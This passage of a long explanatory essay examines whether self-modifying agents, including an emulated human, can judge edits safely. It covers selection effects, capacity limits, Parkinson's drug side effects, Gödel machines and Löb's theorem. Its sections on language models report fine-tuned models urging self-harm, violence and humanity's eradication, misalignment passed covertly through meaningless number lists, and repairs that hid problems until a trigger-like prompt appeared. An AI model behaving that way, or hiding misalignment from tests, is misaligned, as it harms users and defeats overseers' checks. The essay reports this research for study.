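All the options here are worth the same, so the agent loses nothing by choosing an overrated one. If their real values instead vary as much as the errors do, a wider search helps. The best-looking of 10 options then appears to be worth 2.2 on average and is really worth 1.1, while the best-looking of 1,000 appears to be worth 4.6 and is really worth 2.3. The agent overestimates its choice by more after the wider search, but still chooses a better option.

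The search becomes harmful when a few terrible options look excellent. Suppose the woman judges ordinary options perfectly, and their real values follow the bell curve. But 1 option in 1,000 is a trap that looks better than every ordinary option and would leave her 100 worse off if she chose it.

| Options compared | Chance that they include a trap | Average value of her choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | −0.1 |
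| 6 | 0.6% | 0.66 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.53 |
| 100 | 10% | −7.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −62 |

She does best if she compares six options and then stops. With 1,000, she will usually find a trap and choose it.

The plastic fish were a trap of this kind for the pond program. The program may never find them if it compares only a few feeding schedules, but it probably will if it searches everything it could buy for the pond. A better search can therefore ruin the pond even if nobody changes the utility function or the image routine.

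The woman can reduce the danger by discounting unreliable estimates. If real values average 0 and have a typical size of 1, and her estimate has a typical error of e, her best guess is the estimate divided by 1 + e². Suppose she rates a familiar plan at 3 with a typical error of 1, and a strange plan at 4 with a typical error of 3. After the discount, her best guess is 1.5 for the familiar plan and 0.4 for the strange one. But she has to know roughly how unreliable each estimate is, and she won't discount a trap enough if she feels sure of her estimate.

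She could also ask a friend to judge the winning plan. If the friend's mistakes are unrelated to hers, the friend won't overrate the plan on average, because the search didn't select for the friend's mistakes. This protection disappears if she keeps searching until her friend approves a plan, because she is then selecting for plans that fool them both.

### Two gates for richer models

An agent may also want to consider more kinds of models to explain what it sees. A richer set can describe the world more accurately, but it also contains more models that match past observations by luck.

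*Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* makes this precise using the VC dimension, a standard measure of capacity. It is the largest number of cases for which a set of rules can match every possible combination of answers. Suppose the woman predicts whether a friend is upset from how long he takes to reply, using rules of the form "upset if he takes more than k hours". For one reply, she can choose k to match either answer. For two replies, no k works if he was upset after the shorter wait and calm after the longer one, so the VC dimension is 1. If she also allows rules with any list of exceptions, she can match every combination of answers for any number of replies, so the VC dimension is infinite. A perfect match with his past replies then gives her no reason to trust the rule's next prediction.

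If an agent's set of possible rules has a finite VC dimension, learning theory guarantees that, with enough examples, the agent will probably pick a rule almost as good as the best one in the set, whatever process produces the examples. The paper proves that this guarantee still holds after self-modification if and only if all the rules the agent could ever reach, taken together, have a finite VC dimension.

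An earlier version of the paper set the limit for each version of the agent separately, which isn't enough. Suppose each version of the woman can use only one rule, so each has a VC dimension of 0, because a single rule gives each case only one answer. If her edits can lead to any rule, she is choosing from all possible rules when she chooses her edits.

The agents in the paper change themselves only if they can prove that the change immediately raises their utility, but this rule doesn't keep them safe. If an agent's utility function gives a small bonus for greater capacity, and the agent can always find an edit that adds capacity without fitting the current data any worse, then each such edit provably raises its utility. The agent keeps accepting these edits until no amount of data could guarantee that it learns.

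The paper recommends that a change should have to pass two gates:

- **A validation margin.** The new rule must make clearly fewer mistakes than the old one on examples that the agent didn't use for training.
- **A capacity cap.** The new rule must belong to a set whose VC dimension is below a fixed limit. The designer chooses the set before looking at the validation examples, and allows a higher limit only if there is more training data.

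The new rule must beat the old one by a margin large enough to rule out luck. Let ε be the largest likely gap between the measured and true error rates of any rule under the cap, and let τ be the smallest real improvement worth having. The new rule's measured error must be at least 2ε + τ lower than the old one's. If ε is 2 percentage points, τ is 1, and the old rule's measured error is 20 per cent, the new rule's must be 15 per cent or lower. Even if both measurements are off by the full 2 points in the new rule's favour, the old rule's true error is 18 per cent and the new one's is 17, an improvement of one point.

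The capacity limit K keeps the margin ε small. Apart from constants and a term for the chance of failure, ε is proportional to √(K/n), where n is the number of validation examples. If the agent quadruples K, it needs four times as many examples to keep ε the same.

The result's chance of failure doesn't grow with the number of changes, which is its main attraction for an agent worried about compounding risk. If ε holds for every rule under the cap, it holds for every edit the agent could accept. But the gates also allow very few edits. If the agent starts with an error rate of 20 per cent, and the best rule under the cap has an error rate of 5 per cent, it can accept at most 15 changes that each gain at least one percentage point. An agent couldn't make a billion edits this way unless it accepted improvements too small to measure.

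The proof also assumes that the examples come independently from a single source that never changes. That assumption fits a program that sorts photographs better than it fits the woman, whose friends will behave differently as she changes. Most of the results concern edits to one part of the agent at a time. Edits to several parts may add much more capacity together than separately, so the cap has to cover all of them at once.

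The practical evidence is thin. The earlier version of the paper reported simulations that measured test loss, the error on new examples. An agent that kept enlarging its models ended with a test loss of 0.409, while an agent with the two gates stopped after a few edits and ended with 0.350. The current version leaves these simulations out and relies on the proofs.

In a small follow-up experiment on an artificial classification task, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*) kept the set of models fixed and let one learner go on adjusting itself after another had stopped. Accuracy on familiar data was almost the same, at 91.5 per cent for the learner that continued and 91.7 per cent for the one that stopped. But the gap between test loss and training loss was nearly twice as large for the learner that continued, at 0.058 compared with 0.030.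 When both learners received the same corrections, the one that had continued improved about 12 per cent less on new cases.

The reported spread in each measurement is larger than the difference between the learners, and Wang and colleagues call the study a toy. The result would be worrying if it held for larger systems, because an agent could seem as competent as ever while becoming harder to correct.

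Even if the gates work perfectly, they protect learning, not values. They check whether the woman's successor makes better predictions, but predicting when someone is upset can be useful to a swindler as well as a nurse. An edit that improved her predictions but weakened her sympathy could pass both gates. The guarantee also fails if the agent can loosen the gates, so they have to be part of a wider procedure that the agent can't easily rewrite.

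### Do small gains make larger ones easier to judge?

The reader who was happy to add a calculator hoped that the safest gains would lead to others. The upload would learn from experimenting with small improvements, and would also become clever enough to prove that more fundamental changes were safe. If this is right, the woman only needs to be able to judge the next change, because each gain will prepare her to judge the one after.

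As with Fallenstein's emulation, this works only if her judgement improves faster than the task grows. Suppose her first change carries a risk of 1 in 1,000, and each gain makes her 20 per cent less likely to miss a given fault. If each new change also has 20 per cent more ways to go wrong than the last, the risk is multiplied by 0.8 × 1.2, or 0.96, each time. The risk slowly shrinks, and she has about a 98 per cent chance of getting through 100 changes. If each change instead has 30 per cent more ways to go wrong, the risk is multiplied by 1.04 each time, so it slowly grows and her chance falls to about 29 per cent. She would find it very hard to tell which situation she was in, because the first few changes would go well in both.

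The task may grow quickly. If any two parts of her mind might interfere with each other, 1,000 parts make 499,500 pairs to check, and 2,000 parts make 1,999,000. Even if doubling the number of parts also lets her check pairs twice as fast, she has about four times as many pairs, so a full check takes about twice as long. After ten doublings, it takes about 1,000 times as long.

Outside tools largely avoid this problem. A proof checker could help her examine every later edit, while adding only one narrow connection that she needs to examine. The argument for starting small is therefore much stronger for tools than for extra neurons or a richer set of models. She would do well to start with additions that help her find faults, even if others would make her more capable sooner.

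Better tools may not help her check what matters most to her, which is whether a change preserves her values. They can show that a new memory system returns the right names and dates, but she has no formal description of her values for them to check, and getting better at arithmetic won't give her one. A record of safe small changes is also mainly evidence about small changes. Adding 50 tools without trouble gives her good reason to trust herself to add another, but little reason to trust herself to edit her sympathy.

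She also can't assume that limiting herself to modest gains will keep her close to where she started. Tětek and colleagues point out that an agent with a limited ability to change itself may be able to turn it into an almost unlimited one, given enough time. For example, a tool that writes programs could help her build an editor for her own neurons, which could then make changes she would have refused at the beginning.

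## Why are changes to motives and core reasoning hard to judge?

When the emulated woman adds a calculator or doubles her speed, she can check the result against a fixed standard. A sum has a right answer, and a faster brain should pass through the same states as a slower one. She has no such standard if she edits how strongly she feels sympathy or how much evidence it takes to change her mind. She wants the edit to change what she does, so a difference in her behaviour doesn't mean anything went wrong. Afterwards, she also has to judge the edit with the feelings and reasoning it altered.

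### A brain whose parts fit one another

In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people who try to upgrade their own brains are likely to damage them, because each part of the brain evolved alongside the others and works properly only while they behave roughly as they do now. He took an example from Terrence Deacon's book *The Symbolic Species*. People with Williams syndrome, who lack a stretch of chromosome 7, often talk early and fluently but may never learn basic arithmetic, and as children they don't show the usual fear of strangers. Deacon thinks this is because the back of their cortex is unusually small while the front is close to normal size, so signals from the front, including some social emotions, override other signals more often than they should. If Deacon is right, someone who shrank a brain region that handles shapes could lose their fear of strangers.

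One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested an alternative to Deacon's account, which is that people with the syndrome become good talkers because talking is the one skill they can practise. The reader admitted that practice wouldn't explain the lack of fear.

Yudkowsky also expected a brain's tolerance for change to run out. Suppose the woman stays sane as long as the total disturbance from her edits is below 11 units, and each edit adds 2. Five edits leave her well, and the sixth drives her mad, even though it is no worse than the others and would have passed a test on an unedited copy of her. In the earlier formula for compounding risk, each success left the next edit as safe as before, but here each success brings her closer to a limit, and she doesn't know where it is.

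Some faults may take a long time to appear. She could try an edit, feel well for a year, and make a dozen more edits that depend on it before it fails. If her goals shifted gradually, she might not notice, because the emotions she relied on to compare herself with earlier versions would be shifting too.

Yudkowsky cited psychosis as evidence that brains are fragile. Drugs, a tumour or a lack of sleep can cause it, and the leading explanations when he wrote involved chemical imbalances that researchers were still struggling to identify. He didn't rule out enhancement. A much more intelligent helper might change one part of a brain while adjusting the five parts that depend on it and the twenty that depend on those. Someone working alone would have to use trial and error and restore herself from backups.

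### Are people sturdier than this?

Several readers thought Yudkowsky had exaggerated. One cited the biologist Hiroaki Kitano, who considers robustness a fundamental property of living systems. Another pointed out that people sometimes learn to compensate for extreme brain damage, and expected a brain to adapt to moderate enhancements if they came slowly enough. A third said that evolution favours modular bodies, which helps to explain why surgeons can transplant kidneys.

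These replies make it more likely that the woman would go on functioning after an edit, but they give less reason to think she would keep her values. A brain compensates for an edit by changing something else, and that change may affect whom or what she loves. A kidney transplant replaces a part with another of the same kind, so it is closer to a move to equivalent hardware than to an upgrade. The reader who cited Kitano found robustness discouraging, because a system that corrects accidental imbalances will also resist deliberate ones.

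Another reader objected that people's goals change without any editing, and that people are usually pleased with the change because they judge it by their new goals. An upgraded person would probably be pleased too, but that doesn't help the woman decide. As someone replied, a person who deleted most of her intelligence wouldn't regret it either. Most ordinary changes in goals also come about in ways that people accept, which was the test for endorsed growth. An edit that removed the woman's empathy would fail that test even if her successor were delighted with it.

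A more promising reply is that an enhanced person can monitor her own values. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, an essay about enhancing people with brain implants, argues that a person can control her own value drift better than an AI company can control a model's, because she can observe her own inner workings. The essay says that "value stability scales with introspection", so she should improve her self-knowledge along with her intelligence.

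The essay's examples show that knowing about a change of motive isn't enough to reverse it. People with depression often know exactly what has changed and want to enjoy the things they used to enjoy, but can't. An epileptic patient with an electrode in her brain found that pressing a button gave her erotic pleasure, and she pressed it until she neglected all her obligations. She too could presumably have described her condition. The essay also acknowledges that it has no tools for harmful patterns that nobody predicts in advance. And an edit to the woman's core reasoning may alter her introspection as well.

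### A medicine that changes what people want

Nobody has edited an emulation, but doctors do change the chemistry of motivation when they treat Parkinson's disease. People with the disease lose cells that produce dopamine, which the brain uses to control movement and register reward. Dopamine agonists, such as pramipexole and ropinirole, act on the same receptors as dopamine and make it easier to move. Some patients who take them begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively.

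Daniel Weintraub of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues published a large study of these impulse-control disorders in 2010. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, a manufacturer supported the work. The researchers picked 3,090 patients at random during scheduled visits to specialist clinics in the United States and Canada, and interviewed them about four kinds of behaviour. When the team presented its findings at a conference, MDedge reported these rates:

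| Disorder | Taking an agonist | Not taking one |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 17% | 7% |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Problem gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |

If the two groups were otherwise alike, the drug would account for about 10 cases in every 100 patients who took it. But they may have differed, because doctors decide who gets which drug, and HealthDay's *Impulse Control Disorders Common in Parkinson's Disease* notes that the disorders were also associated with other clinical and demographic factors. A single interview also can't show whether the drug or the behaviour came first.

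Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues therefore followed 411 patients over time, all diagnosed within the previous five years. The American Academy of Neurology says that about 87 per cent had taken an agonist at least once. At the start, 20 per cent had an impulse-control disorder. The Hospitalist's *Neurologists may miss the boat on impulse control disorders* gives the cumulative incidence over five years as about 45 per cent, with a strong link to agonist use. If new cases arrived at a steady rate, about 1 per cent of patients would develop a disorder each month, so a one-month trial would miss nearly all the cases. This fits Yudkowsky's warning about faults that appear late.

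The effect also depends on the person. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, a Spanish study of 613 patients, found that agonists raised the risk more at higher doses. Patients with these behaviours were also more likely to have had such a disorder before. A change that is safe for one mind may be unsafe for another with a slightly different history, so the woman can't assume an edit will affect her as it affected her friends.

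It is harder to establish how often patients notice the change in themselves, because researchers mostly learn about a disorder by asking the patient. Someone who considers his new interest in poker harmless may not mention it. One of Yudkowsky's readers described taking a different drug, an antidepressant, which greatly improved the reader's mood and energy but also led to pointless arguments. The reader doubted that a less introspective person would have noticed the new stubbornness. Since this is a single anecdote from someone who did notice, it doesn't show how often others miss such changes.

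The behaviour usually improves when doctors withdraw the drug. Claassen, Kanoff and Wylie (2013), in *Dopamine Agonists and Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson’s Disease*, describe clinical reports of excessive behaviours that resolved after patients stopped or reduced the drug. *Progress of non‐motor symptoms in early‐onset Parkinson's disease*, a review, also says that a lower dose usually helps. In a European survey, *The Parkinson’s Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, most of the behaviours were more common among people taking agonists than among those who had stopped. This is consistent with the other reports, although the survey compared different people rather than the same people before and after stopping.

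This is encouraging, but the patients had advantages that the woman may lack. A doctor who knew about the side effect could connect the gambling with the pills, and nobody had made 50 other changes to the patient's brain in the meantime.

It is also unclear whether the drug changes values or only impulses. A compulsive gambler may hate gambling and ask for help, in which case her values are still intact and can guide the repair. An edit that also changed her values would leave her with no reason to complain. So the Parkinson's evidence supports the claim that a narrow chemical change can alter motives in unintended ways, but only partly supports the stronger claim that the person would stop objecting.

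### Training on bad code

Experimenters can edit language models freely and compare the results with unedited copies. The usual editing method is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with security holes, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. In some answers, the model advised users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence as a way to make quick money, or advocated the eradication of humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Models they fine-tuned on secure code for comparison gave no such answers.

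The rate depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it was 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose afterwards because they gave interesting results, and 6 per cent on 48 questions they had registered beforehand.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained each open model on 5,400 examples of insecure code, trained a copy on secure code, and had both complete 240 neutral sentences. One was about what the speaker would do to someone who had betrayed their trust. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed it with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but after training on insecure code it described tracking the person down with a gun and making them beg for their life.

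The effect appeared in GPT-4o. Of the 12 open models, each trained twice, two showed it in both runs and three showed it in only one. The two models that showed it in both runs had more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A narrow edit can therefore change a model's behaviour broadly, but often doesn't, and repeating the same edit on the same model can give a different result.

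Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned in other ways. In the runs that went wrong, stopping early avoided detectable misalignment while keeping an average of 93 per cent of the new skill. This suggests that overtraining causes much of the problem, though their test could have missed a small amount of drift.

Early stopping may work less well when the training examples resemble the behaviour that people worry about. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on risky financial advice and other narrow data. In most cases, the better a model learned the narrow data, the more misaligned it became elsewhere. They tried several schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the model. None produced a model that learned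 the advice equally well with much less misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein likewise found misalignment harder to separate from the new skill after medical training. Early stopping could avoid untruthful answers in 67 per cent of the medical cases. With code, it avoided misalignment and kept at least 90 per cent of the skill in 71 per cent of the runs that went wrong.

Fine-tuning examples don't have to be harmful to produce misaligned answers. *Position (2026)*, a critique of research on misalignment, reports that 5.88 per cent of a model's coherent answers to Betley's questions were misaligned after fine-tuning on unusual aesthetic preferences, and 4.52 per cent after fine-tuning on scatological ones. Other researchers had found about the same rate with deliberately harmful code. *Position (2026)* treats this as a reason to doubt that such models have acquired anything like evil intentions.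 An agent modifying itself also has reason not to judge a change by whether its subject sounds dangerous.

### Where the effect spreads

If the woman knew where a bad edit was likely to show, she could look there. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that this can be predicted for language models. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's internal activity on the training examples and on 822 test prompts, and measured how far the activity for each prompt was from the average for the examples. Prompts closer to the average drew more evil answers after fine-tuning. The correlation between distance and evil answers averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. The unedited models showed almost no such pattern.

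Rewriting the training examples in another format, without changing their content, cut the rate of misalignment by about half on average. For instance, bad medical advice became a function in a computer program that returned the same advice. The same bad content therefore caused more misalignment when its format was closer to that of the questions asked later.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Li and colleagues chose the layer of each model that gave the best result, although many other layers showed the pattern too. Another model scored how evil the answers were, and its scores correlated at only about 0.6 with human readers' scores.

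Closeness in this sense depends more on the task than on the topic. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) combined three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), and fine-tuned a model on bad examples from one combination at a time. The misalignment spread more easily to other topics with the same task than to other tasks on the same topic. A model that had learned to tutor badly in medicine was likely to tutor badly in sport too. By analogy, if an edit made the woman careless when she advises friends about money, she should check her advice about health before her summaries of the financial news.

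She would also need to look for several kinds of change. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 13 sets of training data and scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out questions on the same subject as the training. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts, used for comparison, showed almost no misalignment. Models with nearly the same overall score could differ greatly in what they did wrong. Similarly, a single measure of the woman's kindness could stay the same while she became more deceitful.

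When Askin and colleagues trained their misaligned models on good examples from almost any cell of the grid, the misalignment fell to nearly zero. But Domingues and colleagues mention research in which some repairs only hid the problem. Those models passed the standard tests but misbehaved again when a prompt resembled their original training.

All this evidence comes from systems that had recently been trained to behave well. Zhang and colleagues raise the possibility that fine-tuning partly overwrites this training and lets older patterns return. The woman's concern for other people is backed by a lifetime of memories, so it might be harder to change. But an edit to an emulation can directly change any connection in her brain, which no experience has done.

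### Can meaningless numbers carry a preference?

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect that makes it even harder to judge an edit by its content. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a model, the teacher, that it loved a particular animal, and had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers in the right format. Then they fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of these lists, without telling it about the animal. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes named the teacher's.

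Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning and found that misalignment could pass from teacher to student in the same way. Reading the training data wouldn't reveal the problem because each list looks like any other list of numbers.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They used LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original parameters alone and adds a small correction to them. The rank of the correction limits how many independent directions it can change. They also varied the system prompt, a short text at the start of every conversation that tells the model what it is. For a teacher that loved wolves, the student's answers mentioned wolves this often when the prompt was the same in training and testing:

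| Rank | Prompt naming Qwen | Prompt naming ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 61.0% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 97.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 128 | 37.1% | 36.0% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 17.9% |

Before the training, the student mentioned wolves 8.9 per cent of the time. A medium LoRA rank transmitted the preference best, and training all the parameters without LoRA transmitted none of it. The prompt mattered even more. The student that mentioned wolves 97.9 per cent of the time with the ChatGPT prompt did so 0.9 per cent of the time with the Qwen prompt. A tester who used only the Qwen prompt would have concluded that the student was less interested in wolves than before.

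Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to transmit a trait. That is reassuring about accidental transmission, but they studied small open models. Cloud and colleagues saw the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't publish the details of how it fine-tunes them for customers.

Askin and colleagues found that a misaligned teacher can also pass on its misalignment without writing any of the student's training text. The student wrote its own answers and was trained on how likely the teacher would have been to choose each word. This passed on more misalignment than training on the teacher's own text did. If the woman has copies of herself check her work, as she plans, and trains herself to write what a drifted copy rates highly, she may absorb its drift even though she wrote every word herself.

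### Is new data more dangerous than a new algorithm?

Quintin Pope, summarising work with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler, suggests that AI systems that improve themselves with new training data pose a greater risk than systems that improve their algorithms, by which he means everything else about the training, such as the model's structure and the learning rate. He argues that a model gets most of its behaviour from its data, while improvements to algorithms have mostly been neutral about values. A different structure may make a model worse at learning from examples in its prompt, but it is unlikely to make the model more hostile. He also doubts that new algorithms will make existing methods of correcting a model much less effective. Finally, when he wrote, language models could already select training data well but were far from human level at AI research. This last reason weakens as models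 get better at research.

Pope is particularly concerned about models that edit the data for their successors. Suppose a collection contains 100 favourable texts about a group of people and 100 hostile ones, and each version of the model discards a tenth of the remaining favourable texts as implausible. After ten rounds, about 35 favourable texts remain alongside all 100 hostile ones. If the growing imbalance makes each new model more biased than the last, the favourable texts disappear faster.

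He draws a parallel with people, whose values change mainly because their culture changes, not because their brains evolve new ways of learning. He also says human values seem to come more from experience and the brain's reward circuits than from the relative sizes of its regions. The Parkinson's evidence supports his point about reward circuits, though it is odd to count a drug that acts on them as new data. Williams syndrome is evidence against his view if Deacon is right that the sizes of the regions are what matter.

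Experiments on language models suggest that data largely determine what kind of behaviour a model picks up, but the training method can determine how much of it spreads. When Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3 per cent of its usual value, 76.5 per cent of the misalignment disappeared with the same data. Nief and colleagues made a preference for wolves appear or vanish by changing only the rank. So a change of algorithm that doesn't favour any values can still be dangerous when combined with data that aren't neutral.

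The woman's core reasoning includes the rules by which she learns, so editing those rules could have this kind of delayed effect. Suppose that watching a cruel film normally reduces her concern for others by 0.001, on a scale where her present concern is 1. If she makes herself learn three times as fast, she will care as much as before on the day of the edit, and she will pass any test of her concern that day. But 100 such films will reduce her concern by 0.3 instead of 0.1. After an edit to her learning, she should be stricter about what she watches and reads until she knows how strongly it affects her. Agents that rewrite their own scaffolding, the ordinary program code around a language model, can also drift without any new training.

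### What the size of an edit tells her

The woman might hope to stay safe by making only small edits. How small an edit is depends on how she measures it. LoRA replaces a table of parameters W₀ with

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where B and A are narrow tables, r is the rank, and α is a number that the experimenter chooses. If W₀ has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. At rank 1, B and A together contain 10,000, or 0.04 per cent as many. Domingues and colleagues cite research that produced emergent misalignment with a single correction of this kind.

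The edit behind this enormous effect is tiny only in the number of parameters that training adjusts. *An Emergent Mirage (2026)* compared a rank of 1 and an α of 256 with a rank of 32 and an α of 64. By the formula above, these settings multiply the first correction by 256 and the second by only 2.

Even with a sensible measure, size says little unless she knows how sensitive her behaviour is to the thing she is changing. Suppose that her kindness K depends on two settings in her brain:

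K = 1 − 50x − 0.001y.

Raising x from 0 to 0.01 halves her kindness, K. Raising y from 0 to 10, a change 1,000 times as large, reduces it by 1 per cent. If she knew that no setting could alter K by more than 50 per unit, she could be sure that an edit of total size 0.0001 would lower K by at most 0.005. Nobody knows such a limit for a human brain. Yudkowsky's point about interacting parts also implies that the sensitivities would change as she made edits.

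Size is more useful when she compares weaker and stronger versions of the same edit. The Spanish patients ran a greater risk at higher doses, and Schreiber and Goldstein's models were safer when training stopped early or used a lower learning rate. If she wants to be less anxious, she has good reason to reduce her anxiety by a twentieth and wait, since the effects of a weak version are likely to be milder and easier to reverse. But she can't assume that a small edit to her anxiety is safer than a large addition to her memory for telephone numbers, or that 20 small reductions will be as safe as the first.

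## Can an agent prove that its successor is faithful?

The woman can't judge whether an edit is safe from its size or subject matter. A proof might show that it is, and Fallenstein thought machine-checked proofs were the only way to get through a billion changes. In *Gödel Machines*, Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) designed an agent that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for proofs, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

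### The Gödel machine

The machine starts with a program in two parts. A problem solver deals with the outside world, and can be any ordinary method for choosing actions. A proof searcher runs alongside it and looks for proofs about the whole program. It reasons from axioms, which are statements that a proof may use without justification:

| Subject of the axioms | Example |
|---|---|
| Hardware | The pointer to the next instruction moves forward by one each cycle, unless there is a jump |
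| Rewards and costs | Total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1 |
| Environment | The inputs come from one of a given set of probability distributions |
| Initial state | The 7th, 8th and 9th bits of memory start as 010 |
| Utility | The goal is the highest expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life |

Other axioms cover arithmetic and probability. The machine can hold a full description of its own code without circularity, just as a programmer can write a program that prints its own code.

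The searcher produces rewriting programs together with proofs about them. It runs a rewriting program once it has proved, for some time t, that

u(switch at time t) > u(don't switch at time t),

where u is expected utility. The time t lies slightly in the future, because checking a proof and making the switch also take time. If t is too close, the machine drops the proposal.

The machine may find a better rewrite later if it keeps searching, so it has to prove that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is the best choice open to it, judged by its own utility function and axioms. He assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they also have to be true, since consistent axioms can still lead to false theorems. The machine may replace its utility function, but only if it can prove that the replacement is better as judged by the old one.

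Some useful rewrites have short proofs. Schmidhuber imagines a machine that begins with a long set-up phase in a world where it earns rewards by pressing a lever. It can easily prove that it should abandon the set-up and press the lever. In another example, it is 8 p.m., the agent's fridge is empty and the shops close at 8.30. The agent doesn't need to plan the route in detail to prove that it should leave now. In both cases it only has to prove which option is better, not how much either is worth.

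Most useful rewrites are much harder to justify. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, provided that a program can list the axioms. Some good rewrites may therefore have no proof at all. Others have proofs that the machine won't find in time. In phase i, its searcher runs every proof-writing program w whose assigned probability P(w) is at least 2⁻ⁱ, for 2ⁱP(w) steps each. Longer programs get lower probabilities. If there are ten equally likely instructions, a program of 30 instructions has a probability of 10⁻³⁰. Even if that program needs only 1,000 steps to write the proof, the search could take about 10³³ steps, or 32 million years on a computer that takes a billion billion steps a second. The machine can improve its searcher, but it has to find the first such improvement with its original searcher.

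The axioms must also connect the rewrite to its consequences. The woman could write axioms about how her processor adds two numbers. But to prove that she should feel a little less sympathy, she would need axioms about how her sympathy affects her friends, and nobody knows how to write those.

Schmidhuber isn't much troubled by these limits, because he thinks that people can't do much either when no proof is available. But people often improve things based on evidence. For example, the woman had good reason to move to new hardware after a successful replay, although she hadn't proved that the move would help her.

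### Löb's theorem

An agent that relies on proofs has a further problem when its successor also relies on proofs, because of a theorem that the mathematician Martin Löb published in 1955.

Let T be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Write T ⊢ φ if T proves the statement φ. Such a system can also express statements about its own proofs. Write □φ for the statement, in T's own language, that T has a proof of φ. Löb's theorem is then:

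If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

In words, if T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true", T can already prove φ. So unless T can prove a particular statement, it also can't prove that the statement would be true if someone found a proof of it in T.

The proof uses a self-referential sentence L: "If T proves this sentence, then φ." Let φ be "edit 7 is safe", and assume that T proves □φ → φ.

1. By its definition, L implies that if □L, then φ.
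2. T can prove that it has a proof of step 1. It can also combine proofs, so if it has proofs of L and of □L, it has a proof of φ. In symbols, □L → (□□L → □φ).
3. Whenever T has a proof of L, it can verify that proof, so □L → □□L.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □L → □φ.
5. By assumption □φ → φ, so □L → φ.
6. This is exactly what L states, so T has now proved L.
7. Since T has proved L, it can also prove □L.
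8. Steps 5 and 7 give φ, so edit 7 is safe.

The argument doesn't depend on edit 7, so if T could prove □φ → φ for every statement φ, it could prove every statement, including false ones. When φ is a contradiction, Löb's theorem gives Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

### How the theorem blocks approval

Suppose an agent takes an action a only if a formal system T proves Safe(a), the statement that a is safe. The agent wants to build a successor that follows the same rule, also using T.

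1. By reading the successor's code, the agent proves that if the successor takes an action a, then □Safe(a).
2. Building the successor is safe only if its actions are safe. So the agent needs to prove that if the successor takes an action a, then Safe(a).
3. To get from the first statement to the second, it needs □Safe(a) → Safe(a) for every action the successor might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this for a particular action only if T already proves that the action is safe.

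The Löbian obstacle is that an agent reasoning in a theory T cannot generally infer that its successor's action is safe from the fact that T proves it safe. The agent can check each of the successor's actions itself, but then it must know them all in advance, which would make a more capable successor pointless. If somebody instead adds to T the axiom that any action T proves safe is safe, Löb's theorem lets T prove that every action is safe. The agent would then approve anything, including an edit that removed its goals.

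The obstacle has little to do with how different the successor is. If the woman followed this rule, she couldn't approve the change from bubble sort to merge sort, because she couldn't prove that she would act safely with the new routine, or even with the old one.

A rule that compares the two routines would allow this change. Schmidhuber offers a relaxed version of his machine that accepts a rewrite if it can prove that switching is at least as good as not switching. If the woman can prove that she will make the same choices with either routine, they are equally good, whether or not her proofs in general are reliable.

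Comparison helps less when the successor will make new choices. Schmidhuber suggests that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher may be easy to justify, because the rewrite takes almost no time. But finding proofs sooner is useful only if acting on them is a good idea. The machine can't simply assume that whatever it proves useful really is useful, because Löb's theorem blocks that step.

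### Successors with weaker systems

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for agents that could approve successors like themselves despite the obstacle. Their agents take an action only after proving that it will either achieve the goal or change nothing that matters. An agent can prove general statements about everything its successor does without having to work out any particular action.

The simplest way around this problem is to give each successor a slightly weaker system. T+1 is T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true, T+2 adds the same assumption about T+1, and so on. An agent using T+1,000 can approve a successor that uses T+999, which can approve one that uses T+998. After 1,000 changes, the latest version uses T and can't approve another agent that uses T.

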